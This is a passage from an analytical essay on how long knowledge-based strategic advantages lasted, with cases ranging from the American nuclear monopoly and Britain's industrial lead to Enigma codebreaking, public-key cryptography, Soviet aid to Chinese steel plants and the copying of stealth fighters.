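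The United States also published a good deal itself. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report left out many technical details but revealed which ways of producing fissile material had worked. Groves allowed this because he thought journalists would soon work out the general picture anyway, and because the report would mark the limit of what scientists could discuss in public. The Soviet government had it translated immediately. The second American edition dropped a sentence about a problem with the reactors, but an American physicist who checked the Soviet translation in 1948 found the sentence there, so somebody in Moscow had evidently compared the two editions. The report probably saved the Soviet project less time than the spies did, because the Soviet Union tried every production method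 at once rather than picking the best.

The American monopoly lasted as long as it did mainly because a nuclear industry took time to build. Soviet scientists had much of the information they needed by the end of the war, but they took four more years to explode a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which had to discover everything itself, took three and a half. If knowledge had been the main constraint, the Soviet Union should have been much faster, because it was copying.

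The United States could not use the bomb without revealing that it worked, and this may have been the most important thing the Soviet Union learned. The Soviet project employed perhaps a thousand people in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only about 400 more. The destruction of Hiroshima convinced Stalin that he had to have a bomb, and two weeks later, on 20 August, he signed the decree that turned the project into a crash programme. This is an extreme example of Arrow's point that using information reveals part of it.

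### Could the United States turn the bomb into influence?

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, saw the bomb as a "master card" in diplomacy. In May 1945 he wrote in his diary that the United States held "a royal straight flush" against the Soviet Union, because the Soviets needed American industrial help and would soon face a unique American weapon. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer, hoped the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" over Eastern Europe.

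At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Byrnes reportedly joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov took a harder line than before. According to Holloway, Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". The bomb made him more careful to avoid war and less willing to compromise.

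The Soviet Union did back down in a few early disputes. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan in August 1945 and gave up the idea when President Harry Truman refused. Soviet troops left Iran in the spring of 1946, two months after an agreed deadline, and Truman later said that a nuclear threat had forced them out. His claim is doubtful, since Holloway finds that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. Iran had also taken its case to the United Nations, and the dispute mattered only modestly to Stalin.

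Germany mattered to him far more. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked all land routes from western Germany to the American, British and French sectors of Berlin, to stop those three countries from creating a West German state. The Western powers supplied the city by air, with more than 200,000 flights in eleven months. In July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain, and described them as able to carry atomic bombs. They could not, and Avey thinks Soviet leaders probably knew this. According to Dingman, American officials doubted at the time that the bombers had helped to settle the crisis, but came to believe that they had as the details faded from memory.

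The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but Avey argues that it helped keep the blockade limited. Soviet forces did not jam Western radar, which would have made the airlift much harder, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes into the city. They also let food and coal reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without having stopped the plan for a West German state.

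Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear attack when they made decisions about Berlin. His case rests on their well-documented general fear of the bomb and on behaviour that fits it. But the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in a war, and had good reason to avoid another with the world's richest country whether or not that country had atomic bombs.

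The bomb gave the United States so little power to extract concessions partly because the country had so few bombs. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) reports that the committee also concluded such an attack could unite the Soviet people and strengthen their will to fight.

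Soviet armies could meanwhile have taken most of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and in March 1949 the British estimated that Western countries could field about ten against them. American planners expected to lose the continent within two to six months and to win it back later, as in the Second World War. Western Europe was in effect a hostage, so the Soviet Union could retaliate severely against an American attack even before it had nuclear weapons.

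American threats were also hard to believe. Truman did not want to use the bomb again, kept it out of military hands in peacetime and said during the Berlin crisis that it was "no time to be juggling an atomic bomb around". From 1946 the Soviet government ran an international campaign against nuclear weapons, partly to make them politically harder to use. Stalin could reasonably assume that the United States would use the bomb in a major war but would not destroy Soviet cities over the make-up of a Polish or Romanian cabinet.

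Bell finds much larger effects in what the monopoly allowed the United States to do. Between 1945 and 1947 the country cut its armed forces from more than 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and its military spending by about five-sixths. Yet in the same decade it took on commitments around the world, including the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries in April 1949. It could also afford the Marshall Plan, which spent $130 billion in 2016 prices on rebuilding Western Europe. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained in 1947 that sea power, industrial capacity and sole possession of the bomb let the United States accept risks that would otherwise be too great. He called the years before any rival could strike back "our years of opportunity".

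Bell's evidence is strong on what American officials believed but weaker on what would have happened without the bomb. He grants that American policy would probably have changed a great deal after 1945 anyway, since the war had left the United States richer and its main rivals in ruins. And no one can show that the bomb prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because few officials on either side expected the other to start a war deliberately.

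Even so, Bell's and Avey's accounts are fairly compatible. The bomb made it easier for the United States to protect its allies, and so helped it found an alliance and a West German state that Stalin wanted to prevent. In that sense it gave the United States a strategic advantage. But it did not force Stalin to give up anything he already held and valued highly, such as control of Eastern Europe, and it fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

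### The case for preventive war

The United States could try to use its monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that Americans could use their "temporary superiority" to insist that every other country disarm, and that for a few years they could enforce this. Bell notes that journalists, senators and senior officers made similar arguments for acting before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

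The idea also reached Truman in an official report. A board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, reported in 1947 that only offensive measures would generally be effective against a surprise atomic attack. It wanted the country to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this, bracketed the relevant paragraphs, and told him that the decision was political. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, had helped write a report that went further, arguing that a country commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America.

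Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks preventive war never became policy partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first, and partly because nobody could say what would justify an attack. Hostile speeches were clearly not enough, and even a Soviet nuclear test might not have been.

There were practical objections too. In 1946, when the Soviet project was at its most vulnerable, the United States had nine bombs and very poor information about where to drop them. By 1949 it had many more, but its own experts did not think the bombs would defeat the Soviet Union, and a war would probably have begun with the loss of Western Europe. Officials who mistakenly expected the monopoly to last until 1953 may also have felt less urgency to decide.

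Some of the boldest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive attack in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

The United States remained ahead after the Soviet test. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949, and for a third only at the end of December, while the American stockpile grew to 299 weapons in 1950. Truman responded to the test by ordering work on a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later.

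## How were industrial leads built, copied and overtaken?

Both the Royal Navy and the American bomb depended on factories. Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its manufacturing lead lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly, although foreigners began copying its industry almost at once. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain made almost 23 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, with less than 3 percent of the world's people. The table gives his estimates for Britain and the two countries that overtook it.

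| Share of world manufacturing (percent) | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

By Bairoch's estimates, British industrial output rose by almost three-quarters between 1880 and 1913, while American output rose more than sixfold. These figures are reconstructed from patchy records, so they are only approximate.

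### Coal, skills and markets

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, defines the revolution by its famous inventions: machines to spin and weave cotton, the use of coal to make iron, and the steam engine. He argues that Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there before it did elsewhere. Early cotton mills were also cheap enough for owners to expand them using profits and local credit.

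Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more of the credit to Britain's mechanics, engineers and millwrights. The first spinning jennies were simple wooden machines that a carpenter could build, but most later inventions needed much more precise work. Berg and Hudson (2021) reply that overseas markets, above all the Atlantic trade built on slavery, did much to develop those skills. Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2026) note that the debate is still open.

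### The bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain's coalfields were fixed in place, but rivals could hire its mechanics and buy its machines. According to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973), Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 to prevent this. One, passed in 1749, made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker to emigrate. In Ireland, a 1785 law set the penalty for recruiting textile workers at a £500 fine and a year in prison.

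John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent several decades collecting English tools for the French government and persuading experienced workmen to move to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes, and offered the workers high wages. Contracts, debts and a passport system then made it hard for the workers to leave France.

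Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill when he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a textile mechanic named John Hague. He sailed to the United States in 1789 without drawings or models, and by the end of 1790 he had built working copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines in Rhode Island. Americans also obtained designs by visiting Britain, as Francis Cabot Lowell did with the power loom in 1810–1811.

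A smuggled machine was of little use without someone who understood it. When a spinning mule, a more advanced spinning machine, reached Philadelphia in 1783, a local mechanic failed to put it together. But once a few trained people had arrived, others could learn from them. Frank Garmon recounts that the English clothier Henry Wansey visited an American mill in 1794 and found that all its machinery had been "made on the spot from models brought from England and Scotland".

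Enforcement was weak. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line of verse that blames an oath on whoever imposes it. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which summarises Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

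In 1824 a select committee of Parliament reported that many able artisans had left Britain despite the laws against it, and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined one. According to Hansard, the laws also kept some workers abroad who wrongly believed they would be punished if they came home. The following year Joseph Hume, who chaired the committee, told the Commons that customs officers could hardly tell prohibited machines from permitted ones. Hansard also records that France charged a 35 percent duty on English machines that could be exported legally, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled.

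Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and repealed more of the old laws in 1825. It kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843, though the government licensed many exceptions. Manufacturers who used the machines wanted to keep them from foreign competitors, and one petition cited the "immense advantages" of exclusive possession. Supporters of repeal answered that England could grow rich by supplying the whole world with machinery, and that the ban drove skilled machine makers to set up abroad (Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*).

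Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. An American Economic Association article (2017) takes a more favourable view, holding that Britain kept most of its engineers and skilled workers at home, so France struggled even though its spies stole blueprints. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, suspects that the ban was porous and points out that New England adopted ring spinning and fully automatic looms long before Lancashire, the centre of the British industry. Those changes came mostly after the bans had ended, so they show only that the bans did no lasting harm to American industry. France's slow progress is better evidence that the bans worked, but France also went through a revolution and more than twenty years of war. The bans probably raised the price of British skill and delayed some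 rivals by a few years, but they did not contain the technology.

### Was it an advantage to start late?

In a 1952 essay, *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers to industry have an advantage because they can borrow the best available machines without paying for earlier failures. The further behind a country is, he argued, the more technology there is for it to borrow and the faster it can grow once it starts. He did not think this happened automatically, because latecomers lacked things that Britain had built up gradually, such as private capital, and had to find substitutes. In Germany large banks financed heavy industry, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state raised the money through taxes.

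The theory is a fairly good description of the countries that succeeded. Juhász and Steinwender (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, report that a few countries had caught up with British income per person by the eve of the First World War, and some had passed it. These countries' governments had often helped by smuggling machines and blueprints, hiring British engineers and subsidising the use of British technology. But Juhász and Steinwender stress that most countries did not catch up, and that nobody yet knows how much of the success was due to government policy.

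Backwardness alone did not make the poorest countries grow fastest. Income differences between countries were fairly small before the Industrial Revolution and then became very large. British income per person was roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today. The 1800 ratio is uncertain because the Maddison Project, which compiles historical incomes, has no direct estimate for Mali before 1950. Estimates for West Africa, used as a substitute, suggest a ratio between 4 and 6. Today's ratio adjusts for Mali's lower cost of living. At market exchange rates, it would be between 45 and 50.

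A small difference in growth rates can produce such a gap if it lasts long enough. British income per person had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's for the ratio between them to rise from 5 to 25 in about 220 years.

Part of the explanation is that a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. *Technology Diffusion* (2022), by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, uses data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to study when each technology arrived and, separately, how intensively it was used. They found that new inventions have been reaching poor countries sooner. The internet arrived there only about six years later than in rich countries. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use new technologies has widened.

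Japan was the only non-Western country to industrialise successfully in the late nineteenth century. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, trace its success to technical books. From library catalogues in 33 languages, they calculate that 84 percent of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and Japanese readers were little better off. Translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery, so the government produced technical dictionaries and paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

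Soon afterwards, between 1883 and 1896, manufactured goods tripled as a share of Japan's exports, to around 60 percent. To test whether the books were responsible, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents. A close match, as in textiles, meant that the industry had much to gain from British inventions. In industries with a match one standard deviation closer, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations, and it did not appear in poor regions that had no such books.

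That timing makes the case persuasive, though Japan is a single example and was changing in many other ways. Juhász and colleagues regard access to technical knowledge as necessary but not sufficient. Their results suggest that countries gained very little from the advantage of backwardness unless they could absorb foreign methods. Published knowledge was nonrival in Romer's sense, but a country still had to pay to make it usable.

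### Did it matter more to invent or to adopt?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who helped devise the formula for strategic assets, applies a similar idea to leading countries in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Such technologies, like electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries. Spreading one takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that turn a specialist's knowledge into ordinary engineering. Many earlier scholars had argued instead that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, known as leading sectors, and collecting monopoly profits from them.

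*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases and includes his reply. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain led because it mechanised many industries, not just cotton. Mechanics' institutes taught engineering at evening lectures, and associations brought engineers together with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany made the great advances in chemistry, but the United States took the lead in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

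In a parallel from military history, Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that in his book he examines how technology contributed to Britain's economic leadership, assuming that it did, and does not try to give an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

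Even this narrower claim has problems. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting the fields whose patents mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more serious difficulty. Ding does not specify in advance which training institutions are effective, so he risks calling them effective because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not worked this out, and says the institutions have taken different forms in different periods. Drezner also finds little politics in the book, although new technologies create losers who may resist them.

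David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger in the early 1990s, when its income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These figures cannot come from the same measure, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people with 85 percent of the income per person would produce only about 43 percent of the output. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was never close to matching the American economy in size. But population cannot explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, which is Ding's question.

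Ding thinks AI is likely to be the next general-purpose technology and that the United States is better placed than China to spread it. He criticises American policymakers for concentrating on stopping leaks of the latest inventions. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception to his theory, because a technology that replaces workers and replicates itself could drive its own diffusion.

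### What made leads grow and shrink

Industrial leads reinforced themselves because a large industry has experienced workers and specialised suppliers, which lower its costs. Juhász and Steinwender explain that a newcomer facing such a rival may never grow large enough to compete. The Napoleonic Wars provided a natural experiment, because fighting and blockades from 1803 to 1815 kept British goods out of some parts of the French Empire more than others. Juhász found in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* that the better-protected regions built more mechanised cotton spinning and still had more of it long afterwards, so British competition had evidently held them back. But Pseudoerasmus notes that French spinners still appeared to lag behind Britain's in output per worker.

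Britain's success also helped its rivals. In 1825 British machine makers had more orders than they could fill in eighteen months, and they wanted to sell abroad. Later in the century British savers put large sums into American railways, which connected American factories to a national market. Meanwhile Lancashire had so many skilled mule spinners that its mill owners had less reason than New England's to switch machines.

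By 1913 the United States had more than twice as many people as Britain, but Bairoch's figures put its manufacturing output per person only about 10 percent higher. Most of the difference in total manufacturing output therefore came from America's larger population. Britain could not have prevented that part of the gap by guarding its inventions better.

Britain was still pulling further ahead of most of Africa and Asia in the decades when the United States was overtaking it. Its lead was self-reinforcing against countries that could not yet use the new machines, but it shrank against countries that could.

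## How durable were earlier advantages that rested on knowledge?

Britain's industrial lead rested on coalfields, factories and trained people as well as on inventions, but some other advantages have consisted almost entirely of knowledge. To end such an advantage, a rival had to learn the secret and then be able to use it. Learning the secret often took only a few years, but gaining the ability to use it usually took much longer where this required skilled people and special equipment.

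### How long secrets lasted

Codebreaking provides an almost purely informational advantage. In the Second World War, German forces enciphered their radio messages on Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with rotating wheels. By the summer of 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read much of the German navy's traffic, and the Admiralty used the decoded messages to steer convoys around waiting submarines.

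On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel. The Germans made the change only as a precaution and had not discovered that anyone was reading their messages, but Bletchley Park lost almost all access to the U-boat traffic for more than ten months. In October British sailors boarded a sinking submarine, *U-559*, in the Mediterranean and saved its codebooks. The books helped the codebreakers find that U-boats sending short weather reports set the fourth wheel to a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the three-wheel version. By mid-December they were reading the traffic again.

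It is hard to say how many ships the Allies lost because of the gap in their codebreaking. U-boats sank more than a thousand Allied ships in 1942, but many of these were sailing alone off the American coast, where there were no convoys to redirect. Each navy also trusted its own cipher while the other was reading it. German codebreakers were reading much of the Allied convoy cipher during the gap, and continued until the Allies replaced it in June 1943.

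Britain could also have lost its advantage by using it carelessly. When it learned of an enemy supply convoy in the Mediterranean from Enigma messages, it usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft over the ships before attacking, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected more than once that the British were reading his signals, but his experts assured him that Enigma was safe.

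In 1927 British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off diplomatic relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then adopted one-time pads, which use each key only once and are unbreakable if used correctly. Arrow's point that using information reveals part of it is especially important in codebreaking, because the victim can end the advantage by changing its cipher, without having to copy anything.

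Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, yet the public learned what they had done only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it. Britain's access to any particular cipher was much less secure than that secret. The Germans changed their Enigma settings constantly, so Britain needed a large organisation to keep breaking them.

A mathematical discovery remains valid when an enemy changes its cipher machines, but other people can make the same discovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange enciphered messages first had to share a secret key, which often meant sending it by courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encipher a message, and keeps a second, secret key that deciphers it. Three employees of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British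 agency that grew out of Bletchley Park, worked out the main ideas before American academics did.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical method using large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| A way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

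American researchers developed public-key cryptography without a leak from GCHQ, because the growth of computer networks had made the need for it obvious and the mathematics that GCHQ's Clifford Cocks used had been in textbooks for generations. GCHQ's lead of two to six years brought Britain little, partly because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the method convenient. By the time GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, the public version was protecting purchases on the internet.

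Some secrets in the same field lasted longer. By 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard for the American government knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency, which already knew of it. Academics published the method only around 1990. Nobody can list the discoveries that are still secret, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look faster and more certain than it is.

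### What was a bomb design worth?

Knowing an encryption method is nearly enough to use it, because an ordinary computer can carry it out, but weapons require much more. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret project in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear bomb. The aim was to find out how far a country could get using only published information. The project was named the "Nth Country Experiment" because officials worried that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

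David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The project took three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected. Dobson and Selden submitted their design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. After they had briefed officials around the country, James Frank, a weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or truck could have carried it.

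Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a country's ability to build a bomb was limited by access to fissile material, not by scientific know-how. The project's own cost estimates support the point about material. The design took about three person-years of work, while a plant to make the fissile material would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees.

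The second part is overstated, since nobody built the bomb. The physicists also had help that a small country might have lacked. They used Livermore's computers, and they could describe a test in writing and have experienced bomb designers calculate the result. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about nuclear weapons, but that most technical people thought it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding".

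The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose idea of "uninventing" the bomb depends on this distinction, interviewed American weapons designers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recount that during the war the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing a bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Britain later tried to copy one of the bombs designed there. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, Britain took longer than the Manhattan Project had and produced a significantly different design. Its delay, like the Soviet Union's, can't be attributed to missing skill alone, because both countries also had to build plants to make fissile material.

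Dennis describes the Livermore laboratory, which the United States opened in 1952. Its designers had enough material and access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The case is an imperfect test of copying, because the designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon.

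American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable nuclear weapons designer, and the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. But governments have repeatedly developed the skill from scratch. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper, because it causes early failures and makes a programme slower and more expensive. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

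### Machines with and without teachers

Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so the effect of skill is hard to separate from that of other factors. Steelworks provide better evidence. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build copies of entire Soviet factories, in a programme worth about 45 percent of China's 1949 gross domestic product. China was to receive machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts were to spend an average of three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

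In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed 304 steel plants in this programme until 2000. Soviet deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, as the alliance collapsed, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then some plants had received everything, some had machinery but no training, and others had neither.

| Received by 1960 | Plants | Later performance |
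|---|---|---|
| Machinery and training | 98 | Output and productivity about 20 percent above the machinery-only plants within 20 years, and about 50 percent above them after 40 |
| Machinery only | 91 | Ahead of plants that received neither for some years, but with no significant advantage after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Continued with older Chinese equipment |

Accidents often decided which group a plant fell into. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to duplicate the same works in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts arrived late, partly because their translators needed more time to learn Chinese. They had trained workers only at Baotou when the Soviet Union called them home. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw modern equipment, but the workers were "copying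 Soviet designs and products without thinking" and had to scrap an enormous amount of what they made.

During the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, only the trained plants produced more high-quality steel, developed new processes and adopted modern machinery. They eventually replaced the Soviet equipment as it became obsolete. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, but firms linked to the machinery-only plants did not.

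Because the three groups of plants were similar before the Soviet deliveries, the training itself probably caused much of the difference. Managers in a command economy had reasons to exaggerate their figures, although Giorcelli and Li point out that other people in the industry checked the reports and that customers could tell how much steel they had received. The study is less conclusive about tacit knowledge, because the training included classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, much of which was available in books. It does show that plans and machines were worth much less without people who understood them.

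The Soviet experts took their technical documents with them when they left China, but the people they had taught kept the knowledge. This limited how much the Soviet Union could weaken China's steel industry by ending its aid.

Japan's experience a century earlier suggests that people could sometimes learn from books much of what a teacher would have taught them. Juhász and colleagues present evidence linking Japan's industrial growth to translated technical books, and they also describe how difficult it was to learn without such translations. Japan's first modern cotton mill began with an English book about spinning. Ishikawa Masatatsu, the adviser who set up the mill, could not read English, so he had to wait a year for a Dutch translation. He opened the mill in 1867, eleven years after a local lord had hired him.

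Seeing foreign machines did not teach people much either. American officers brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to Japan in 1854, but for years afterwards Japanese gained only about 100 new words a year. The rate rose to around 500 after the government produced an English–Japanese dictionary in the 1860s, and to more than 1,000 after a larger one appeared in 1871. One translator, for example, coined *denshin* (telegraph) from the characters for "electric" and "message". Only eight Japanese translations of Western technical books appeared between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900.

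Japan's experience may have differed from China's because Japan was also preparing people to use the books. The government invested in elementary schools and universities and hired foreign experts. Large cotton mills opened their own training schools, where many of the textbooks were translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. By 1910 Japan's modern spinning and weaving mills produced almost as much per unit of capital as Britain's, according to figures that Juhász and colleagues cite. China's spinning mills reached 79 percent of the British level and its weaving mills 66 percent.

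Cotton spinning was also an old technology by then, and manuals described every stage of it. Some Soviet blast furnaces were so new in the 1950s that the experts had to learn to operate them before they could teach anyone in China. Written instructions are probably most useful once a technology is old enough for people to understand and describe it well.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complicated to describe in written instructions. They reject the idea that Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness", the benefit latecomers get from copying, still applies to the most advanced weapons. In their view, a country gains from copying only if it can easily acquire the skills and facilities needed to use a foreign design, which they call absorptive capacity, and if the inventor's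 know-how reaches it quickly.

Around 1900, both conditions often held. Self-taught mechanics could build aircraft engines in their own repair shops. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce produced a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Germany used similar general skills to match *Dreadnought*.

Weapons then became far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each added part may interfere with any of the others. A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most of these pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and they learn how mainly through experience.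 Gilli and Gilli cite the former American defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal when it cannot be written down.

Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar. They explain in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that China had a great deal of help. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, Russian and Chinese specialists examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and Chinese hackers later targeted American secrets. Yet in 2019, 14 years after the F-22 entered service, Gilli and Gilli judged that no other country had fielded its equal. China's J-20 still had weak engines and flight software problems. Stealth aircraft must also be manufactured with extreme precision,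 because three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make one visible to radar.

Japan's F-2 fighter is useful evidence because secrecy was a much smaller obstacle. Japan was rich and technically advanced, and it had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It based the F-2 on the American F-16, but the political scientist Stephen Brooks found that it was no better and cost at least twice as much.

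In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley questions Gilli and Gilli's main comparison because *Dreadnought* rearranged existing technologies, while stealth depended on cutting-edge research. He thinks precision-guided weapons would be a better modern parallel, since they also combine existing technologies. China seems to have mastered them more successfully than stealth. Farley adds that Gilli and Gilli leave out legal barriers to the spread of technology. His first objection is serious, since with only two main cases, Gilli and Gilli cannot easily show whether Germany did better than China because battleships were simpler or because *Dreadnought* was a different type of invention.

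Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli reply that being second may be of little use, since a small flaw can let radar detect an aircraft. They accept that tactics and electronic warfare can make up for part of the gap.

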